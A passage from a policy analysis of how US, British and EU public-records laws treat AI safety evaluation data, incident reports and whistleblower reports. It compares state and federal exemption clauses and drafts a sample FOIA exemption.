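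CAISI's records could also show whether a decision was based on technical evidence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's export controls took it offline in June, and that the test had little influence on the decision. Two months earlier, the White House had removed a former Anthropic researcher days after he took charge of CAISI. Some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason, according to the *Journal*. These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources and do not prove favouritism. Releasing the conclusion of CAISI's evaluation would help the government's case if the centre found the model dangerous, but if it found little danger, the public would have good reason to ask why the government acted.

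Congress could instead examine the records in private, which would protect the developer's secrets. This works only if someone with the power to compel an answer asks. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but his statement *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says neither gave as much information as the members had requested. Members of the minority party usually cannot compel an answer, but anyone can file a FOIA request and go to court if an agency refuses.

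Both parties have reason to keep that power, because each will sometimes be out of office. Americans for Prosperity (2023) announced in November that its sister foundation had filed FOIA requests about why President Biden had used emergency powers to regulate AI. Under President Trump, the same political movement and groups that usually oppose it are asking for the framework.

### Lessons from product safety

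Section 6(b) is the clearest evidence of what can happen when a company has a special say over the release of safety information. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) releases information that would identify a manufacturer, it must normally give the company 15 days' notice and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. The company can object, and since 1981 it has been able to sue to stop the release. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that section 6(b) also applies to records requested under FOIA.

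In October 2009 Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held babies at an angle. Doctors already advised that babies should sleep flat. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) reports that staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission became alarmed in early 2018, when they counted 15 infant deaths associated with the product. That May the agency warned about "inclined sleep products", a term few parents would have recognised, without naming the Rock 'n Play.

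Parents learned about the danger because CPSC staff, answering a request from the magazine *Consumer Reports* in early 2019, accidentally included data that identified the product. The magazine said it would publish, and within days Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers. The House investigators found that neither the company nor the agency had been planning a recall. They linked more than 50 deaths to the product over its ten years on sale, and the Consumer Federation of America later put the number at almost 100, including at least eight after the recall.

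Section 6(b) was only one cause of this disaster. Fisher-Price ignored warnings from doctors and foreign regulators. The company and the CPSC had known of injuries and deaths since 2012, but the agency waited until February 2018 to tell the company that it thought the product was unsafe. The secrecy rule therefore explains the lack of a public warning in roughly the final year much better than in the years before.

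Legal delays and slow officials also held up warnings in other cases. Public Citizen (2019) told Congress that the CPSC had taken an average of 209 days to warn the public in 46 cases between 2002 and 2008, and blamed this partly on the agency's lack of urgency. The agency later fined the manufacturer in each of these cases, so they may not be typical. Secrecy also hid the agency's slowness from people who could have complained about it. An AI exemption could similarly hide a failure to act on a dangerous flaw that CAISI knew about.

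Businesses defend section 6(b) because a false accusation can ruin a product's reputation, and no later correction will fully repair it. Crowell & Moring's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* describes the right to sue before a release as among the most important protections companies have. Gregg replies that courts have generally found the disputed information accurate. In one case, the CPSC violated the section's procedures when it announced that a company's dolls were hazardous, but the judge found nothing misleading in the announcement.

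Despite these rulings, the warnings to companies may have led to some errors being corrected before anyone sued. The CPSC can also overrule companies' claims of inaccuracy, and in 2014 it told companies 203 times that it was doing so. A short chance to correct mistakes would be reasonable for AI developers too, but submitter notice already gives them one for confidential information, without a special exemption.

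The comparison with AI is limited in an important way, because someone could use a description of an unfixed flaw to attack an AI model, whereas nobody could use a list of infant deaths to hurt another baby. Section 6(b) is therefore a reason for caution about keeping the incident reports in item (d) and the conclusions in item (f) secret, but a much weaker reason to publish the technical details in item (b).

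### Lessons from drug trials

Drug regulators have a closer equivalent of CAISI's evaluations. Companies give the FDA their trial results, and FDA staff write their own reviews. Erick Turner and colleagues compared these reviews with articles in medical journals for their 2008 paper, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They obtained some reviews from the FDA's website and others from researchers who had requested them under FOIA.

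The study covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in journals and 11 appeared in a form that the researchers thought made the drug look effective. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

Without the government's reviews, nobody could have measured that gap. AI developers also choose which of their test results to publish, and CAISI's reports could show whether the published results are representative. But drug companies must give the FDA their data to sell a medicine, whereas developers can decline to work with CAISI. Drug trial results also rarely help anyone plan an attack. The drug evidence is good support for releasing an evaluator's scores and conclusions, but not its attack prompts.

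In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023), law professor Christopher Morten suggests a compromise in which agencies could share confidential records with researchers and journalists who accept conditions that keep the information from competitors. CAISI could let outside scientists study its transcripts on these terms and publish their conclusions. CAISI would need a separate programme for this, because an agency cannot limit a FOIA release to people it trusts. Officials would choose the researchers, so the programme could not replace the public's right to request records.

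### The difficulty of taking secrecy back

A broad exemption could be hard to repeal. Trade secrets count as property under the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency under a promise of secrecy. As Hattingh explains, the government could not break that promise by publishing the data, but it could publish data that Monsanto submitted later, when the law no longer promised secrecy.

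This protects companies from a government that breaks its promises, and developers would reasonably want the same protection. But lower courts have sometimes gone further. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a state law on publishing tobacco ingredients, although the state had never explicitly promised to keep them secret. The court relied on a long legal tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients private. An AI exemption could begin a similar tradition before anyone knows which test results will matter most for public safety.

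Secrecy laws can also survive for political reasons. Democrats introduced a bill to repeal section 6(b) in 2021, but it did not pass. The CPSC proposed changes to its rules under the section in 2014 and 2023, but withdrew both proposals (CPSC 2025). If Congress starts with a narrow AI exemption and dangerous records still get out, it can extend the exemption to new submissions. But Congress may not be able to narrow a broad exemption for records that developers have already handed over, because it may have to keep its promise of secrecy for them.

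## Drafting the wording and limits of an exemption

An exemption may be hard to narrow later, so it needs careful wording from the start. Congress has examples to work from. California and Illinois have exempted certain AI safety records from their public-records laws, and a bill in the House of Representatives would exempt others from FOIA. All three clauses protect whole types of document without requiring officials to show that releasing a particular one would do harm.

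### The clauses compared

California's clause is in SB 53, at section 22757.13(f) of the state's Business and Professions Code. Illinois followed with SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The main federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 4 covers what developers must publish and report. Section 5 covers reviews of the very largest developers by what the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. The bill grew out of a longer draft, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

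| Law or bill | What is exempt | Harm test | Time limit | What must still come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports; companies' reports on catastrophic risk from internal use of models; employees' reports | None | None | Redacted safety frameworks and model reports; anonymised annual report on incidents from 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same three, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers | None | None | Redacted frameworks, model reports and audit reports; anonymised annual report from 2029 |
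| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | IVOs' assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials | None | None | Redacted assessment report and a summary, within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Nothing, though officials must restrict access to incident reports | As in existing law | As in existing law | Redacted frameworks, model reports and compliance audits; anonymised annual report from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act draft | The official summary mentions no FOIA exemption | None mentioned | None mentioned | Redacted frameworks and model reports |

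Both states' clauses protect the report that someone submits, so neither clearly covers what officials write about an incident. If a California official wrote a memo concluding that a developer had reacted too slowly, the state would need some other ground to withhold it.

SB 53 also protects only California's copy. The state may pass an incident report to the federal government, where FOIA would apply to it. California could then refuse to release any of item (d) in the sample submission, while CAISI would have to justify each passage it withheld from the same report.

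The Illinois clause cites the wrong section. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30", but the rules on those reports are in section 20. Section 30 covers how the Act fits alongside other laws. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a whistleblower's safety should not depend on that.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require incident reports within 72 hours. The state's general Freedom of Information Law applies to records that its agencies hold, but it lets them withhold business information if release would substantially injure the company's competitive position, as well as anything another statute exempts. Its test for business information is therefore closer to the old federal test than to the clauses in California and Illinois.

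### Where the federal proposals stand

None of the federal proposals is law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), most of it then became 11 separate bills. The House Science Committee approved them in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

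The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting, which makes the treatment of those reports under FOIA more important. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then, so there is still time to correct the wording.

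Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft. After Politico published the draft in October, the company said it would revise the part that overrides state laws, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). Neither account mentions a FOIA clause, but this is only weak evidence that the draft lacks one, because both focus on how the government could block a model and what would happen to state laws.

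In the June 2026 policy paper behind the bill, Anthropic (2026) proposed exempting incident reports to the government from public-records laws, "consistent with existing state law". This proposal is more explicit than any request in the company's 2025 submission to the White House, and it covers a type of record that the FRONTIER Act does not exempt.

### What the FRONTIER Act would exempt

Section 5(r) exempts "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials disclosed to the Under Secretary", a new Commerce Department official for AI security. An IVO would write an assessment of each very large developer at least every six months, and the developer would publish a redacted copy. The exemption therefore matters mainly for the redacted passages. A journalist who thought a company had redacted too much could no longer ask a judge to examine those passages under FOIA.

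Section 5(r) also does not mention the "supplemental report" that an IVO must send within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. The developer has no duty to publish these reports. A court might treat them as a kind of assessment report, but if it did not, they would have no special protection from a FOIA request.

The attorney general can also demand unredacted material under section 5. Documents sent only to the attorney general have not been "disclosed to the Under Secretary", so the exemption may not cover them. State attorneys general can also opt in to receive assessment reports, and a FOIA exemption does not apply to requests made under state law.

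Section 4 of the House of Representatives bill contains no FOIA exemption. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and officials would have to limit access to people with "a specific need to know". That rule covers security inside the government and does not mention FOIA, so an agency answering a request would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 and show that release would do harm. The same is true of the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers would send, normally every three months.

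Section 4 creates another set of sensitive records. When a developer redacts a document that the section requires it to publish, it must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Those copies would have no more protection from FOIA than companies' other submissions have now.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two sections differently, because the public has a strong interest in learning about incidents and Exemption 4 would still protect a developer's trade secrets in an incident report. But the bill protects an IVO's general conclusions more strongly than the details of an unfixed flaw. If the aim is to prevent attacks, the details of the flaw should have the stronger protection.

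### The 2009 citation rule

Another law qualifies as an Exemption 3 statute under FOIA only if it leaves officials no discretion to release the information, sets particular criteria for withholding it, or refers to particular types of matter to be withheld. Under the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, any statute passed since then must also specifically cite 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3), the paragraph that contains Exemption 3. This requirement makes it harder for Congress to create an exemption by accident, or for someone to slip one into a long bill unnoticed.

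Section 5(r) cites only section 552, which is the whole of FOIA, and not the paragraph that contains Exemption 3. Two appeals courts have refused to overlook the lack of that citation in the Tiahrt rider, a clause in spending laws that stops the federal firearms bureau from disclosing gun-trace data. The Second Circuit, in *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. ATF* (2020), and the Ninth Circuit, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2021), held that the 2012 version of the rider was not an Exemption 3 statute because it did not cite the paragraph.

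The government would have a better argument for section 5(r) than for the Tiahrt rider, because section 5(r) plainly tries to create an exemption from FOIA, while the rider does not mention FOIA. Judges dislike readings that leave a clause with no effect. The Supreme Court also said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about drug sentences, that one Congress cannot bind a later one, and that the later Congress may depart from an earlier law by implication. A requester would answer that the 2009 rule requires a citation to a specific paragraph of FOIA, and that Congress knows how to include one, as it did in the cyber-sharing law of 2015. The outcome is uncertain enough that no developer should rely on the present wording.

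If section 5(r) failed, Exemption 4 would still protect some of the material, because an IVO, unlike CAISI, is a "person" outside the government.

The omission is probably an oversight, since the bill has other imprecise references, including several to lettered subsections of a definitions list that has only numbers. Replacing "section 552" with "section 552(b)(3)" would fix the omission.

### Choosing what to protect

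A drafter can define protected data by the document it appears in or by what its release would reveal. California and Illinois use the first method. A clerk can easily tell whether something is an incident report, and companies know in advance which documents will be protected. But this method withholds the date and outcome of an incident along with the flaw that caused it.

A definition based on content, such as "a method that defeats a safeguard", leaves harmless facts open to requests, but it takes more expert time to apply. Officials could reduce the work by starting with any annexes the developer had marked as dangerous, as long as they did not treat the marks as decisive.

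The definition should apply no matter who wrote the information or which agency holds it, so that it covers a working attack that CAISI's staff discover and email to the Energy Department. But officials could use an exemption for government-written records to hide their own mistakes, so the categories need to be narrow, and the law should list what falls outside them.

### Whether to require harm

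The foreseeable-harm rule does not apply to information withheld under an Exemption 3 statute, so an agency has to show harm only if the new statute requires it. If the exemption covers working instructions for a weapon, the definition already identifies the danger, and a separate harm test would add little except legal work. A broader category, such as all descriptions of safeguards, needs a harm test, because without one an agency could withhold a paragraph that the developer had posted on its website.

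If an exemption covers data whose release "could" help an attacker, officials can nearly always claim that it applies. If the word is "would", officials would have to explain how release helps an attacker, but this test may be too strict where nobody can be sure what an attacker already knows. The phrase "could reasonably be expected to", which FOIA uses for several of the law-enforcement harms, sets a standard between the two, and judges have long experience with it.

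A law that lets officials withhold data based only on their judgment of the public interest may not qualify under Exemption 3. In *FAA v. Robertson* (1975), the Supreme Court accepted a law of this kind, which let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold reports on airlines if it judged that the public interest did not require their release. Congress amended Exemption 3 the following year to overturn the decision, adding the requirement for particular criteria or types of matter.

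### When protection should end

None of the clauses in California, Illinois or the FRONTIER Act has a time limit. A limit set in years is predictable, but one tied to an event, such as a security fix, better matches how long release would cause harm. However, the developer usually learns of the event first and has little reason to announce it if it wants to keep the data secret.

The law could end protection after a specified event or a fixed period, whichever comes first. Some flaws will outlast any fixed period, so a senior official should be able to extend protection. Agencies may extend it out of habit, but requiring a new written reason each year would make that more tedious and give a court something to examine.

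A time limit on protection for particular data is different from an expiry date for the whole exemption. The repeated lapses of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 left companies unsure whether their next report would be protected. Congress can require a review of an AI exemption after a few years without making the exemption lapse.

Any time limit should be in the law before developers submit anything. Given the ruling in *Monsanto*, a company that knew from the start that its protection would end after two years would have a much weaker claim that the government had taken its property.

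### Congress, other agencies and the states

FOIA does not let agencies withhold information from Congress, but a new law that says only that officials "shall not disclose" AI test data might give them an excuse to do so. The exemption should state that it does not apply to Congress, its auditors or the agencies' own inspectors general. Companies may reply that members of Congress leak, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. Officials can reduce the risk of leaks by putting dangerous details in a separate annex, but if the law kept those details from Congress, nobody outside the executive branch could check how officials used the exemption.

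The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well for emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model. The Secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days, in unclassified form as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The public would see less, because the bill requires final orders to be published in redacted form but not provisional ones, which can last up to 45 days.

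Other agencies also need access, because the experts who can judge a biological or nuclear danger mostly work outside the Commerce Department. California and Illinois let officials share incident reports with other parts of government, but the officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. This flexibility is useful, but the provisions do not specify what protection a shared copy will have. A federal clause can specify it by attaching the exemption to the information itself, whichever agency holds it.

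Copies held by state governments are harder to protect. Congress could override state public-records laws for this information, as it did in 2015 for cyber threat reports. That would stop a requester from getting a working attack from whichever state had the weakest exemption. But it would take away access that state legislatures chose to give their citizens, so an override is easier to defend for attack methods than for whole assessment reports.

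### Protecting whistleblowers

California and Illinois exempt employees' reports completely, which helps protect the employees from being identified. In Illinois the reports come from employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At most companies that is a small team, and a colleague might identify the author from a single technical detail. But a complete exemption also hides the warning. If several employees told the state that a model was dangerous and officials did nothing, nobody could learn this through a records request.

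A better rule would protect the employee's identity and anything that would reveal it, and leave the rest to the ordinary exemptions. Officials would sometimes need to withhold nearly everything, but they would have to justify it by the employee's safety rather than the company's reputation.

The exemption should also say that it does not stop employees from reporting dangers. Companies sometimes tell staff that information is secret by law, and a new secrecy law would make that claim more convincing. The Great American AI Act draft would have banned retaliation against AI workers who lawfully report violations of federal AI law, with double back pay as one remedy, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such section. Adding a FOIA exemption without restoring that protection would make information harder to get from both the government and employees.

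### Public summaries and redactions

Both state laws and the FRONTIER Act require an annual report that combines information about incidents and removes companies' names. Such reports would work well for thousands of car crashes, but there are so few frontier developers that officials will often have to choose between effectively identifying the company and saying almost nothing. A reader told only that the state reviewed three incidents last year would not know whether anyone got hurt or whether the same control failed each time. None of the three provisions expressly requires officials to publish the report, but they must send it to the legislature and the governor or president, which will usually make it public.

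A short summary of each incident, with the basic facts and whether the developer had fixed the problem, would be far more useful. Companies would lose some anonymity, but the summary would omit technical details. Officials could delay any summary that would reveal a flaw before it was fixed.

Someone has to check the redactions in documents that companies publish themselves. California and Illinois let the developer decide what to redact, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. In Illinois, however, state officials have a right to see only the redacted version of an audit report, so they cannot easily tell whether a justification is true. For the same reason, the exemption for unredacted audit reports in the state's possession may protect few documents.

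The FRONTIER Act goes further for IVOs' assessments. A company may redact only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect things like trade secrets, security or personal privacy. If the Under Secretary, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full report in private. A developer that breaks the publication rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, which would give it some reason to comply with an adverse decision.

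This procedure is good but has two weaknesses. It covers only assessment reports, not the frameworks, model reports and audits that developers publish under section 4, and only officials can start a review. A state attorney general of the other party might challenge a redaction that embarrassed the administration, but a researcher would have to persuade one to do it.

Anthropic suggests another check, in which an outside evaluator reads the full version of a developer's risk report and publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. Under its proposed standard, a reader of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk to someone who has read the full version. This tests whether the redactions mislead readers, which can't be judged from the amount of text removed. The evaluator would need to be independent,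 since the developer would choose and perhaps pay it. The opinion could supplement an official review but should not replace one.

### A sample clause

The following clause is limited to the dangers that existing exemptions handle badly. It leaves ordinary business secrets to Exemption 4 and CRADAs.

> (a) A federal agency shall withhold from the public the following information, whoever created it, unless it is already public in a similar form:
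>
> (1) working instructions for making or using a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon;
>
> (2) a working method of defeating the safeguards of an AI model or the security of the systems that hold it; and
>
> (3) anything that would identify an employee who reported a danger in confidence.
>
> (b) This information is exempt from disclosure under 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3).
>
> (c) Protection under (a)(2) ends when the method stops working or two years after an agency first held it, whichever is sooner. The agency's head may extend protection for a year at a time by publishing a finding that release could reasonably be expected to help attackers.
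>
> (d) This section does not protect test scores, an evaluator's conclusions, the fact that a safeguard fails, the date and effects of an incident, or the government's own rules.
>
> (e) The agency shall publish a summary of each incident within 60 days of receiving a report. It shall publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days of the model's general release or within a year of the test, whichever is sooner. A summary may omit information that this section or another exemption protects.
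>
> (f) This section does not limit any lawful report by an employee or disclosure to Congress, the Government Accountability Office, an inspector general or a court.

The word "shall" in (a) leaves the agency no discretion, and the categories are specific, so the clause should meet the older conditions for an Exemption 3 statute. Paragraph (b) satisfies the 2009 rule. The clause does not need to create a right to sue, because FOIA already lets a judge review a refusal afresh. The clause omits the phrase "as determined by the agency" because it would encourage the judge to accept whatever officials decided.

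Paragraph (d) does not require an agency to release everything the paragraph lists. Another exemption may still cover some of that information, such as the scores of a model that is not yet on sale.

### Applying the clause to the sample submission

| Item | What the clause protects | What it leaves to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Access to a model with safeguards reduced | Weapons instructions in saved answers; prompts that still work | Model weights; the testers' topics and methods |
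| (b) Description of the safeguards | Working ways around them | The design itself, including filter thresholds |
| (c) The developer's dangerous-capability test results | Weapons instructions in questions or answers | Scores; reusable questions that are not hazardous |
| (d) Incident report | A method of attack that still works; a confidential whistleblower's identity | Everything else, including commercial details |
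| (e) List of customers proposed for early access | Nothing | The whole list |
| (f) The evaluator's own report on the model | Working attacks and weapons instructions, even if CAISI wrote them | Scores, conclusions and advice |

Item (f) shows the main benefit. If CAISI's staff write a prompt that defeats a developer's safeguards, the agency can withhold it from the public and still send it to the engineers who need to block it. If an agency mistakenly decided to release the prompt, the developer could bring a reverse-FOIA suit, because a law would now forbid the release.

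The clause would treat item (d) very differently than California does. CAISI would have to publish a summary within 60 days, and a requester could ask for the rest, while California could keep its copy of the report secret indefinitely. Developers may dislike this, but the clause would protect the part of the report that could help a thief better than current law does.

The filter thresholds in item (b) are a borderline case because a skilled attacker might use them to design a method of attack, but they are not a method themselves. Adding "information that would help a person to develop such a method" would cover them, but it would also cover much of the published research on AI safety. Exemption 4 or a CRADA is a better way to protect the thresholds, since they are the company's own confidential data.

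Officials would also have to find out whether an attack still works before they released details of it. For a model on sale, they could usually run the prompt again, which would take minutes. A flaw in a company's network is harder to test, so the agency would have to ask the developer. If the developer never replied, protection would end after two years unless the agency's head extended it.

The hardest case is a prompt that works on many companies' models and that nobody knows how to block. Paragraph (c) would let the agency keep the prompt secret for as long as the agency's head published a new finding every year. Those findings would reveal to the public, including attackers, that a serious weakness remained. This is a real drawback, but paragraph (d) already entitles people to know when a safeguard has failed, and an attacker would still have to find the prompt.

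## Protecting data given to evaluators in Britain and the European Union

An exemption from FOIA would not protect copies of a developer's data that other governments hold. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement, much as CAISI does, while the European Union's AI Office has legal power to demand documents and access. In both places, officials often have to weigh the public interest before withholding a company's data. American agencies do not have to do this under Exemption 4.

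### How the British Act covers the institute

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone, in any country, ask for information that a British public authority holds. It covers every government department, and therefore the AI Security Institute, which is part of one. Until July 2026 the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Response* (2024) answered questions about the institute's San Francisco conference within a week. It explained how guests were chosen but withheld their names as personal data. The government then announced that it would split DSIT's work among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, so requests should go there.

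Departments normally have 20 working days to answer a request, or longer if they need time to weigh the public interest. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

In Britain, a developer has fewer rights to oppose a release than it would in the United States. An official code encourages departments to consult companies before releasing their information, but the Freedom of Information Act does not require it. A developer that opposes a release cannot complain to the Information Commissioner and would have to ask a court to stop it. It should therefore insist that its agreement with the AI Security Institute promise notice before any release.

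### The British exemptions

Three exemptions matter most for a developer's data.

| Section | What it protects | Must officials weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 41 | Information obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over | Not under the Act, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest test |
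| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests | Yes |

When officials must weigh the public interest, they may withhold information only if the case for secrecy is stronger than the case for release. If the two are equal, they must release it.

Section 41 is the natural exemption for documents that a developer hands over in confidence. It is less useful for the access agreement itself, because a tribunal held in a 2006 case about an airport's deal with Ryanair that a contract is generally not information one side obtained from the other.

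The public interest can also defeat a claim of confidence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish leaked company papers that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing machine, because courts were relying on the machine to convict drivers. A confidential report showing that a model's safeguards do not work would raise a similar issue.

Section 43 covers a document no matter who wrote it. The exemption applies only if there is a real and significant risk of commercial harm, and a department should get evidence of that risk from the company instead of guessing. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepted the exemption for some papers on ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment.

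Information doesn't have to be classified to be protected under section 24, so the institute could withhold a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards and still send it to engineers without security clearances. Departments can sometimes redact a document instead of withholding all of it. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), DSIT had first withheld the whole of a report connected with the 2024 general election, then released it with redactions. The Commissioner upheld the redactions, and the requester's appeal was pending. A separate exemption, section 23, protects anything that came from or relates to the intelligence agencies, and departments don't have to weigh the public interest before using it.

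British law also protects dangerous information that has no commercial value better than American law does. Section 38 covers information whose release would be likely to endanger someone's safety, and section 31 covers information whose release would make crime harder to prevent. Neither is limited to law-enforcement files. Officials must weigh the public interest under both, but they would be very unlikely to decide that it favours publishing instructions for making a pathogen.

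British departments can claim several exemptions at once. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, the Home Office cited six, including sections 24, 31 and 38, to withhold all of one unit's reports and their titles. The department took more than six months to review its refusal.

### What people have asked for

The Commissioner does not appear to have ruled on any request for the institute's access agreements or unpublished test results, though the institute has plenty of material that could be requested. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had tested more than 30 models and had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies.

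Some of the agreements are public, at least in outline, unlike the framework for the American federal review. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. A freedom-of-information request can show whether an agreement has led to anything. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that a consultancy learned from one that DSIT had run no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI. Broad requests are more likely to fail, because a central department can refuse one that would take more than 24 hours of staff time.

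Ministers have resisted saying which models the institute tests. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director later told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

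The closest decision about other AI records, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), gives some idea of how a dispute might go. It concerned an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications. The Commissioner let the Home Office withhold the information under section 41 and under section 35, which protects government policymaking. Section 41 can only have covered information that outsiders supplied, so the decision does not let a department withhold its own findings under that section. Section 35 would fit the institute less well, since a technical test of a company's model is not necessarily part of making policy.

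Other requesters have been more successful. When the tax authority refused to say whether it held information about its use of generative AI, a tribunal ordered it to answer. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* explains that the public interest in accountability outweighed harms the tribunal considered speculative. In ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), the Commissioner rejected a claim that records about AI tools could stay secret because the department intended to publish them. The institute also says it aims to publish results where it can, but that aim alone would probably not justify a refusal. While testing continues, the institute would have a better argument under section 22A, which protects unfinished research if early release would harm it.

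### The research agency outside the Act

Parliament chose not to apply the Act to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which it created in 2022 to fund ambitious research. Ministers argued that answering requests would slow down a small agency meant to move quickly and take risks. They said its annual reports and outside audits would keep it accountable. Critics replied that DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, has to comply with FOIA and receives only a few dozen requests a year.

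ARIA's exclusion from freedom-of-information law is a weak precedent for exempting the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted to spare ARIA paperwork, not to protect dangerous information or trade secrets. ARIA also mainly gives out money, whereas the institute examines companies whose products could harm the public. The exclusion does not cover copies of information that ARIA sends to a government department.

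### Confidentiality under the AI Act

Two European Union laws apply to the same documents. Article 78 of one of them, the AI Act, requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential business information, including trade secrets and source code, as well as investigations and security interests. Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities.

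An article on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators may disclose information only when "strictly necessary" while a company can often block access just by asserting that something is secret. The complaint about secrecy claims is plausible, but the one about disclosure seems mistaken, because in the 2024 text of the Act "strictly necessary" limits what authorities may request, not what they may release.

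Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to respect confidentiality in accordance with EU and national law, which includes Regulation 1049/2001 on public access to documents. It is therefore probably not a complete exemption from public requests, though no court appears to have settled how the two laws interact.

Under the 2001 regulation, EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, can request documents that the Commission wrote or received. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It must refuse if release would undermine public security, defence or international relations, and no public interest can override that. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The requester normally has to identify a specific public interest,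 since a general appeal to openness is rarely enough. If the arguments for and against release are equally strong, the document stays secret, whereas under the British rule it would be released.

### Model reports and the *PTC* case

Developers that sign the EU's general-purpose AI code must give the AI Office a safety and security report on a model before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report covers the model's most serious risks and how the developer is reducing them, so it overlaps with items (b) and (c) in the sample submission. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), the AI Office gets the full text, except for what national-security law requires the developer to remove. The public gets at most a summary, without details that would weaken the safeguards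 or reveal sensitive business information.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe such arrangements as layered, with the most sensitive information going to the smallest audience. However, a request under the 2001 regulation could cover the full report, and a case about drugs is the best guide to what would happen then.

PTC Therapeutics gave the European Medicines Agency a clinical study report to get approval for a muscular dystrophy treatment. In 2015 another drug company asked for the report, and the agency decided to release it with limited redactions. PTC argued that the whole report was confidential and that the agency should have presumed it was.

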